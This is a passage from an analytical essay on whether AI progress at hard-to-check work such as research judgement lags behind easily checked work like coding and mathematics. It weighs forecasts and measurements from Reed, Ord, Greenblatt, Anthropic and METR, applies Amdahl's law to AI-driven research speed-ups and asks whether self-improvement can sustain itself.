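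Reed is right that a better learning method can't use data it doesn't have, but this applies mainly to a model confined to a data centre. A model that starts a job gets some data on its first day, and could use it if it learned as quickly as a person. Reed replies that researchers could not perfect such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This reply is less convincing, because researchers could test how fast a model learns unfamiliar games or invented programming languages, where performance is easy to check. They would still have to find out whether it learned as fast in a law firm.

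Reed gives two reasons to doubt that simulation would fill the gap. A simulation needs a way to judge attempts, and automated researchers can't build a reliable one for work they don't yet understand. Even in software, automatic graders accept code that a project's maintainers would reject.

Ord's other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want through what they buy, and some of this information doesn't exist until they face the choice. For example, Ord says an AI learning by trial and error to run a café at a profit might first have to run 100,000 cafés at a loss.

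Reed considers the point about markets more fundamental but also more speculative. It gives good reason to doubt that a simulation could show which new product will sell. But human managers can't observe preferences that don't exist yet either, so the point alone doesn't explain why AI would lag behind them. Reed's argument also requires that managers have learned something from past markets that no record contains. That is plausible, but he offers little evidence for it. Some hard-to-check work, such as choosing a research direction in pure mathematics, doesn't depend on customers.

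### Better scores without general superintelligence

If all four steps hold, AI researchers working in an isolated data centre would improve only what they could measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed imagines a future Claude 8 trying to make Claude 9 better at becoming president of the United States, with only a test of that skill to go by. Claude 9's scores could rise without any improvement in its ability. He calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", meaning rapid gains on tests that don't amount to general superintelligence.

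Reed makes an exception for coding and some legal, marketing and communications work, because an AI company can be its own customer for these. Much of AI research could also qualify, since a company that trains a model soon finds out whether the model is better at the company's own work. His argument is therefore consistent with AI research speeding up a great deal while most other skills lag.

Ord told 80,000 Hours that Reed's essay frustrated him at first because Reed seemed to confuse intelligence with capability. In Ord's version, a system could become extraordinarily intelligent inside a data centre and emerge like a brilliant new graduate. It would be the best applicant for any entry-level job, but nobody should make it chief executive of Apple. He guesses that reaching senior level would take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job.

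Ord suggested that AI systems might learn these skills faster if thousands of deployed copies pooled what they learned, which would help with rare problems such as an unusually difficult client. But his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that copies working through the same year would have experience of only that year. Ord added that pooling would not prepare them for a once-in-a-decade crisis. Ord's account is more plausible than Reed's because it doesn't require intelligence itself to depend on practice. It is also a weaker forecast, since the lag would end within months at the lower end of his range.

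Ord sees a similar gap within mathematics, the most checkable subject. He was impressed when AI disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. But there are infinitely many true statements, and he told Wiblin (2026) that somebody has to decide which are interesting. Inventing a new field, as Claude Shannon did with information theory, is harder still. Ord said AI had not shown it could do this but might soon.

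### What would count against the view

Much of the case depends on models remaining poor at learning on the job. Patel argues that if models will soon teach themselves at work, AI companies have little reason to build skills into them one at a time beforehand. If they won't, he doesn't see why anyone expects human-like AI soon. Good learning on the job would weaken some of Reed's premises much more than others.

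| Premise | If models learned well on the job | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill needs practice | Still true, but a little practice might be enough | A model trained only on code and mathematics does well at unrelated professional work |
| Practice data does not exist for most work | True before the model starts work, but less important afterwards | A model reaches expert level from written descriptions alone |
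| Better sample efficiency cannot help | False once the model has a job | A newly deployed model reaches senior level faster than people do |
| Simulation cannot replace real use | Possibly still true, but less important | A model trained in simulated businesses beats experienced managers at its first real one |

Several new companies are working on this kind of learning. Clark quotes one of them, Noeri, as saying that most AI today is "trained once and then frozen", and that its own research shows learning after deployment can unlock new capabilities. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder call synthetic data "a big mistake", which fits Reed's emphasis on real experience. If these companies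 succeed, however, the lag Reed predicts could be much shorter.

Even if all four of Reed's premises were true, hard-to-check skills could catch up within a few years if businesses adopted AI quickly and shared their data. One reader of his essay replied that companies will deploy AI in the easiest industries first and train it on feedback from managers there. Reed agrees that skill will come through deployment, but expects the process to be laborious.

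Outsiders will find it hard to tell these possibilities apart, because developers rarely publish enough about their training data. If a model is good at town planning in 2028, its skill may have carried over from code, or its developer may have bought a thousand planning exercises to train it on. Only carry-over would count against Reed's first premise. An easier test would be to put a model into an organisation it has never encountered and measure how long it takes to work as well as the experienced staff.

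## The view that the lag will be short

People who expect a short lag agree that models are worse at research judgement than at writing code. But they think judgement is improving at a similar rate from a lower starting point, so models will soon be as good at it as they now are at code. Anthropic makes this case with figures from its own staff's work. It says every capability it can measure has followed the same upward curve so far, including less exact ones such as code quality, and that it has not yet seen progress slow.

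If that is right, the rate of improvement matters more than the size of the gap. Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months in two kinds of work, but is 16 times shorter in one than in the other. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so the weaker kind is 16 months behind. If the weaker kind doubled only once a year, those four doublings would take four years, and the stronger kind would be much further ahead by then. Anthropic's evidence bears on which case is closer to the truth.

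### Measurements inside Anthropic

Anthropic tracks how often Claude Code, its programming agent, succeeds on tasks of different difficulty. The hardest are open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude succeeded on 76% of these in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the debugging flag responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days.

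A Claude model counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction, so a mistake that the engineer overlooked could pass as a success. Engineers may also hand over different work as models improve, and Anthropic warns that such changes can move the figures in the short term.

A bigger problem is that open-ended tasks can still be easy to check. Nobody knew at the start why the training jobs were crashing, but anyone could see whether the crashes had stopped. The 76% figure is good evidence that Claude can work from a vague request, but much weaker evidence about work where the result is also hard to judge.

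The quality of code is relatively hard to check, because tests can't show whether another engineer will find a program easy to understand and build on. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agree.

Anthropic's other main measure concerns research. The company took sessions from early 2026 in which researchers were investigating an open question with Claude, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark, and found 129 moments where the researcher took a wrong turn. It showed various models only the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos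 Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had erred, so these figures do not show that Claude has better judgement than they do. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choices only as a fixed baseline for comparing models. It also ran the test on 127 moments where the human's next step was strong, and the models did better only about 20% of the time. Suppose Mythos Preview does better 64% of the time when researchers err and 20% of the time when they choose well. It would then match them overall only if they erred about 68% of the time.

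The 20% result eases the worry that the judge simply preferred Claude's suggestions, since such a judge would not have turned down so many of them. But nobody carried out the suggestions, so the judge had to compare the known outcome of the human's choice with a guess about the outcome of the model's.

The trend is more informative than the level, though it is imprecise. With 129 moments, a rough 95% interval for the 13-point improvement runs from 1 to 25 points. The improvement also looks slower than the one in coding. The odds of a better suggestion than the human's rose from 1.04 to 1.78, a factor of 1.7 in five months, while the odds of success on open-ended coding problems rose about ninefold in six months. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the numbers are better evidence that both skills are improving than that they follow a single curve.

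Picking the next step in an investigation is a smaller decision than picking what to investigate. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can close the remaining gap in choosing goals. METR (2026), an independent group that tests AI models, saw the newer Claude Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. Anthropic thinks progress could stall at this kind of judgement but considers that unlikely.

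### Progress that a pass/fail verdict hides

METR has also asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers. Its staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This result does not rule out progress, since each generation of models could come closer to a useful design than the last and still score zero.

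*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post by a researcher at the AI safety programme MATS, gives an example of how this can happen. The researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, a small image classifier has to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two players take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The models had to write code to train the classifier and to run the players, which choose their moves by searching ahead. Each model made three attempts, and the researcher counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met.

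On a pass-or-fail basis, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, when most suddenly worked. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 could define a digit classifier, but it failed to train it on so few pixels, had the players move at random or made some other basic mistake. One of o1's three attempts contained a genuine search and debate. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close, with small errors such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents work toward the same result.

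Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. If a model meets each of 14 requirements independently with probability p, it meets 14p of them on average and all of them with probability p¹⁴.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 70% | 9.8 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 98% | 13.7 | 75% |

A user who only wants working code would hardly notice an improvement from 50% to 70%, even though it is large. When a model improves from 90% to 98%, it meets about one more requirement, but it goes from usually failing to usually succeeding.

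The researcher also concludes from the experiment that some tasks people now call uncheckable may seem so because models' attempts at them are still too poor. In 2023 this task would have looked impossible to train on, because the attempts were so bad that a checker could hardly have ranked them. Once models began to get parts of it right, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones.

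This fits the way RLVR works, since a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. It is harder to reconcile with the researcher's other finding. If the list could already detect progress between the models of 2023, it must have given some attempts different scores. Both conclusions can hold if attempts varied more between those models than within each one.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the task could always have had a scoring list. The 2018 paper described the experiment, so somebody could have written down the 14 requirements before any model came close to meeting them. Nobody can write such a list for judging whether a research direction is promising, and experts may disagree about a direction even after years of work on it. Better attempts would not remove that difficulty. The experiment also covers only one task, which is mostly code, and newer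 models may have seen more discussion of the paper in training.

People could also use hidden progress to explain away any flat result. Measuring partial success on hard-to-check work, as the researcher recommends, would guard against this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does so for one part of research judgement by asking models which of two safety research proposals is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. If successive models moved steadily towards 77%, that would be evidence of progress even if none of them had yet proposed anything worth doing.

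### Skills that models used to lack

People have often been wrong to assume that AI will keep getting better at what it already does but will not acquire new skills. In 2021 models could not reliably do arithmetic, and they could write only short snippets of code, which people had to check for errors. They now write most of Anthropic's code and settle mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so it would have been a mistake to plan as if the weaknesses of 2021 were permanent.

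Arithmetic, code and mathematics are all easy to check, so someone who expects a long lag would also have predicted these examples. Anthropic gives more relevant examples of skills that models once lacked: explaining why a joke is funny, working out what another person believes, and solving linguistic riddles. It suggests that models may acquire research judgement too.

Most people can explain a joke, however, and the internet has many explanations for models to learn from. Models have fewer examples of excellent research judgement, because few people have it and those who do seldom write down how they use it. Ord's argument that imitation stops producing improvement near the top of the human range is compatible with all of Anthropic's examples and still predicts a lag. A list of past surprises also omits the skills that people expected models to acquire but models still lack.

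In a February 2026 interview with Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a theory of why models should keep gaining new skills. OpenAI's first GPT model learned from a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web, and models began to do things that nobody had trained them to do. For example, a model could continue a list of house sizes and prices by working out roughly how the two were related.

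Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same path, with developers moving from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. This is his answer to Patel's objection that companies would not buy so many training environments if models could learn on the job. He says Anthropic uses a wide range of environments so that models will generalise beyond them, not to teach each skill separately. He also says Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks it can check to tasks it can't, though he gave no measurements. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, mostly agrees but adds that models' skills work less well away from the tasks they were trained on.

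Amodei is "almost certain" that there is a reliable path to hard-to-check skills. His remaining doubt is about work such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing method CRISPR. If he is wrong, he expects models to do everything that is checkable and only part of the rest. He thinks AI will handle software engineering from end to end within one or two years, and he is 90% confident that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" will arrive within ten. He expects it sooner, but the ten-year forecast would allow a lag of eight years.

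### Large programming jobs are vague too

Another argument for a short lag is that coding can't get very far ahead. Tests make it easy to judge a program that takes a few hours to write. A project that takes people months may give few clear signs of whether it is going well, and its goals are often vague. Models would then find long programming projects about as hard to learn from as short tasks in less checkable fields, and progress in coding would slow until other skills caught up. In one reply to *AI 2027 is a bet against Amdahl's law*, a critique of a forecast of very fast AI progress, the writer also expects less uneven automation. The writer regards research judgement as a fairly general skill, which would make it easier for a model to apply what it learned in one field to another.

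Greenblatt's revised estimates count against part of this, because they put some kinds of coding far ahead. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete at a given success rate. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt says he had expected time horizons to be about four times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's standard set of tasks. He now thinks they are about 20 times longer, and that well over 100 times is plausible.

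The argument for a short lag is stronger for ordinary programming. Greenblatt thinks time horizons on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work are only two or three times shorter than on METR's set, and that this difference isn't growing quickly. If time horizons on all these tasks double every four months, the recent trend that Anthropic cites, a factor of two or three is a lag of four to six months. A factor of 20 is about 17 months, and a factor of 100 is a little over two years. These figures are all for software, so the lag may be longer for work such as choosing a research agenda.

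Faster progress would shorten any lag. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. If research judgement sped up as much as everything else, it would catch up in half the time. But the figure comes from a single index of overall capability, which can't show whether judgement kept pace.

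The length of the lag may also depend on why a task is hard to check. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* argues that the hard-to-check category groups together very different tasks. One reader of the post expects AI to automate tasks that are hard to check only because checking is expensive much sooner than other hard-to-check tasks. For example, a company can pay lawyers to grade thousands of contracts, but it can't pay anyone to find out this year how a ten-year research programme will end.

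## The view that skill at checkable work is enough to speed up AI research

Models' poor research judgement may matter little if they can speed up AI research anyway, because faster research would bring later advances sooner, including whatever eventually gives models better judgement. Greenblatt finds this plausible, although he thinks judgement is improving substantially more slowly than models' general ability to work as agents. In the April 2026 Redwood Research post, he puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%. He raised this from about 15% partly because models had begun to complete huge software projects that were easy to check.

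### Which parts of AI research are easy to check

In Greenblatt's view, only a modest part of current AI research is easy to check. Most experiments take a lot of computing to evaluate, or need judgement to devise, set up and interpret. He isn't very confident about the boundaries, but his sorting looks roughly like this:

| Work | Easy to check? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification | Yes | A small run should match a slow version that is known to be correct |
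| Building well-specified internal tools | Yes | Tests can cover what the tool should do |
| Improving prompts and the software around a model | Often | A good, cheap benchmark may already exist |
| Building training environments | Unclear | It is hard to tell whether an environment is sound, or how much harm flawed ones do |
| Speeding up a full-scale training run | No | Only expensive experiments can show that the change did no damage |
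| Choosing and interpreting large experiments | No | This takes both judgement and a lot of computing |

Models are already very good at some of the work near the top of the table. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

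### How bottlenecks limit the speed-up

Speeding up one part of a job by 52 times speeds up the whole job by much less. Suppose a research project takes ten days, with eight spent on checkable work such as writing code and two on deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the checkable work ten times faster, that work takes 0.8 days and the whole project takes 2.8, which is about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if the checkable work took no time, the other two days would remain, so the project could never go more than five times faster.

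In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

When AI helps with only half the work, making that half 100 times faster instead of ten times faster barely speeds up the whole. Greenblatt therefore expects very high skill at checkable work to speed up AI research moderately by default, after which companies would soon hit another bottleneck.

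Anthropic thinks a smaller share of the work needs human judgement, and puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage. It argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never acquires good judgement, Anthropic expects progress to keep compounding, because each researcher can direct far more work than before.

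If direction-setting took 5% of the time, the limit would be a 20-fold speedup instead of a fivefold one. But some work that AI can do would still be slow. To see what breaks in a full-scale training run, a lab has to pay for the run and wait for it, however capable the model that studies the results.

### Replacing judgement with small experiments

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of the work stays the same. Greenblatt thinks models that were wildly superhuman at checkable tasks might avoid the law's limit on speedup by running enormous numbers of small experiments. He imagines models that do checkable tasks a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people but are no better than current models at anything else. He expects that they would still accelerate AI research massively, probably through a very different mechanism from today's.

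In a less extreme example, suppose one idea in 50 would improve the next model. A researcher with good judgement might narrow the list until one in five of the remaining ideas works, and would then need about five full-scale tests for each success. Someone choosing at random from the original list would need about 50.

A model without judgement could instead try all 50 ideas on tiny AI systems first, using each small experiment as a checker. If 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones pass, about 16% of the ideas that pass will be good, close to the researcher's 20%. If 70% of the good ideas and 50% of the bad ones pass, only 3% of those that pass will be good, and the model will have gained almost nothing.

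Small experiments can therefore replace judgement only as far as they predict full-scale results. Some algorithmic improvements may not show up in small systems at all, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much progress depends on them. Somebody also has to think of the 50 ideas, and Greenblatt suspects that a shortage of good ones would limit what very small experiments could achieve.

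Judgement matters most when experiments are expensive. Greenblatt thinks AI research would speed up massively, and might be fully automated, if models could get more out of expensive experiments than the best human researchers do. But he says this would effectively require judgement at least as good as those researchers', which seems several years away at the current rate of progress.

He also describes a condition that is easier to meet. As he understands it, much current progress comes from fairly unexciting research, so extremely fast engineers with only mediocre judgement would still speed up progress a lot. Models might resemble such engineers after a moderate improvement in judgement. People would still supply ideas and some direction, while models worked alone on stretches of work that would take a person months.

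Greenblatt's own attempts to automate research suggest that models are partway to automating it. On small AI safety projects, they completed tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Their poor judgement was the biggest obstacle, and he often made up for it by having them work much more thoroughly, which included a lot of low-value work. He also asked a model to improve something in AI research that was already well optimised. It made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. It spent most of its effort on small adjustments because it was not very good at finding better ideas or deciding which to pursue.

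### Agents that beat two researchers on a set problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published a more successful example. It gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other.

Anthropic scored the work on a scale with two fixed ends. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did by itself, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. The score is the share of that gap which a method closes:

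share of gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, closing 23% of the gap would mean reaching 64.6%, and closing 97% would mean 79.4%. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Two people working normal hours for a week would put in about 80 hours, so the agents may have had around ten times as long.

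The agents designed every experiment themselves rather than just carrying out a researcher's instructions. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, so the agents could always easily find out whether an idea had worked. The result also did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. This matches the case in the example of the 50 ideas where too many ideas pass the small experiment and then fail at full scale. The agents are good evidence that many easy-to-check attempts can replace some of a researcher's judgement about what to try next, but much weaker evidence that the method improves the large models a company wants to build.

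### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest outside study of whether AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR had limited access to both internal systems and unreleased models.

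METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

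METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Taken literally, this means AI has added about 70% of the old rate of progress, and other causes about 20%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of those other causes. It also found that AI working fully on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. This fits Greenblatt's view that models make researchers much faster without replacing their judgement.

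Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public material, and METR says it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR did call it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but it also said that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations.

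METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, most of which models can practise against a checker. Anthropic could be using models' skill at checkable work to improve that skill faster, while their judgement improves at its old rate, which would widen the gap between the two.

### Another explanation for the acceleration

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*: Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The best models on the Epoch index began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared, and most of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but show one of about the same size in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not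 good enough at the time.

If nostalgebraist is right, checkable tasks still caused the acceleration, but as training material rather than through models doing research. METR partly agrees about late 2025, when it thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a role. They disagree about why progress has stayed fast since then. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, says Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI with the sustained pace. If progress speeds up again without a comparable change in training methods, a late benefit from reinforcement learning would be a much less convincing explanation.

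### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI did cause most of the acceleration, it must be making researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra works this out in three steps:

1. Progress in AI comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double. For example, if each had been contributing one unit a year, algorithms would now have to contribute three. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
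2. Researchers also need computing for their experiments. If labour and computing matter equally, the rate at which algorithms improve is proportional to √(labour × computing). With computing fixed, a rate two to three times higher takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help just to keep up the pace. Cotra guesses that they now need to be about ten times as productive.

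She means that researchers would get as much done as if they did everything, including thinking, reading and writing, ten times faster. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated the figure at about 12.

Earlier estimates were much lower. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was four times as much, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Greenblatt calls a true fourfold gain very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) puts the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times a few months later. Kwa (2026) starts from the eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's staff merge. He finds that if the new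 code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies more than a twofold gain from coding agents alone. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

These estimates cover different months and somewhat different kinds of work, but a tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's sorting. By Amdahl's law, AI can make researchers ten times as productive only if it speeds up at least 90% of their work. If most research is not easy to check, then either models already help a great deal with the hard-to-check parts, researchers have switched to projects that suit AI, or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Greenblatt may have been too cautious, since he had expected AI research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

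Davidson thinks METR's result rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, held by some economists, on which more research labour would have made little difference without more computing for experiments. He still thinks a shortage of computing could slow progress later, which he always found more plausible. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

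### Objections to a self-reinforcing loop

Nathan Lambert, first author on the Tulu 3 paper that named RLVR, accepts that AI will make AI research faster but doubts that the gains will build on one another for long. Lambert (2026) explains in *Lossy self-improvement* that a runaway loop requires models that can keep improving themselves, larger improvements each time, and no growing losses along the way. He expects losses to grow because adding more agents to a problem leads to more repetition, and AI systems become harder to improve as they become more complicated. He therefore expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

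Lambert's main objection is that agents can be very effective at improving one number, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, but a better number doesn't always make a model more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together. He says more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when developers are trying not to damage the model's other skills. This is a serious problem for the plan to replace judgement with small experiments, because ten changes might each pass a separate test and still interfere with one another in the finished model. Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 experiments.

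Lambert wrote in March 2026, months before METR's assessment. The reported acceleration is some evidence against his view, but it doesn't refute it, because he had predicted a year or more of rapid progress before the losses dominated. He also expected models to improve at the kind of narrow, measurable tasks that make up most of METR's evidence.

The writer and futurist Ramez Naam tries to put a number on the loop. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement r times as large. The total gain is then

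1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), as long as r is less than 1

A loop sustains itself only if r is at least 1. If the real loop is five to ten times too weak, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds only 11% to 25% to the progress that would have happened without it.

If METR's guess is right and AI has added about 70% to the old rate of progress, r is about 0.4 in this simplified model. That is at least twice Naam's estimate but still well below 1. AI could therefore have sped up research a great deal without being close to a runaway loop, although r might rise as models improve. One argument in Naam's September essay was that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment weakens that argument more than it weakens his conclusion.

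Greenblatt's argument doesn't require a self-sustaining loop, since even a steady doubling of research speed would shorten the wait for better judgement. Lambert's objection is harder to answer, because the research needed to improve judgement may be hard to check. If AI made only 30% of that research ten times faster, that research as a whole would go about 1.4 times as fast, and an advance that would have taken six years would take a little over four.

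## How wide the gap is now

How long it would take AI to develop better judgement depends partly on how far behind its judgement is today. The forecast was that AI skill would rise fast where work is easy to check and lag elsewhere. By December 2026, the evidence for the fast rise was very strong. The evidence for the lag was reasonable, but it came from a few small tests, most only months old.

### Open problems in mathematics

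On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for transforming vectors, such as rotations and stretches. Rotating a globe moves nearly every point but keeps the line through the poles in place. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, where that subspace is larger than a single point and smaller than the whole space.

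Claude's paper constructs an operator that has no such subspace, so the answer is no. According to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Eight days earlier, OpenAI had released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. Both concern linear programming, the problem of finding the best option under linear limits, such as the cheapest mix of foods that meets nutritional requirements. The permitted mixes form a polyhedron, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and one of its corners is always a best choice.

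The first solution is an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The second disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a polyhedron. Any two corners of a cube, for example, are at most three edges apart. The disproof passed the proof checker Lean, as Huiberts and the mathematician Gil Kalai reported in November. Together, the results mean that a computer can always solve these problems efficiently, but not always by moving from corner to corner, as the classic simplex method does.

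A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, also appeared in November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes how the prime numbers are spread out.

These results are about the strongest evidence there could be for the first half of the forecast. Generations of leading mathematicians had failed to settle some of these questions, and a computer can check the answers. But failed attempts rarely become public, so outsiders can't tell how often the same models tried to solve a famous problem without success. An answer that would be easy to check can also remain hard to find. According to Quanta Magazine, P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science, was still open on 3 December. Mathematicians had also identified all of these problems as important long before any model worked on them.

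Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed how it trained the models. Long practice against a proof checker is the obvious explanation for their performance, but more mathematics in pretraining or much more computing per problem could also explain much of it. AI is therefore doing very well where it was forecast to, though possibly for other reasons. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic can't show which explanation is right. METR says some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what was removed.

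### A test that stays the same

Breakthroughs are hard to compare over time because every problem is different. Anthropic's test of how much a model can speed up training code is better for measuring a trend, because the company repeats it with each new model. Speed-ups multiply, so it makes sense to count them in doublings:

| Who did the work | Speed-up | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| A skilled person, in four to eight hours | 4 times | 2.0 |
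| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | about 3 times | 1.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 52 times | 5.7 |

In 11 months, Claude went from slightly fewer doublings than a person achieves in a working day to nearly three times as many. This probably understates the improvement, since doublings are usually harder to find once the obvious waste is gone.

Anthropic calls this superhuman, which is fair if the comparison is with what a person can do in a day. It gives no figure for a person with a month or for a team of specialists, so the test doesn't show that Claude could beat the best experts if they had plenty of time. The result also depends on how inefficient the original code was.

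A large gain on a test like this may save people much less time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot on similar work, in which people were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

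Anthropic released those two models about four months apart. If people's speed rose by another factor of 1.8 every four months, they would work about five times as fast after 11 months. Over the same length of time, the speed-up on Anthropic's test grew 17-fold. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's test measures how fast the code runs and the other measures how long people take to improve it. But the pace of research depends on people's time, and gains in it look smaller.

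### Software projects that take people months

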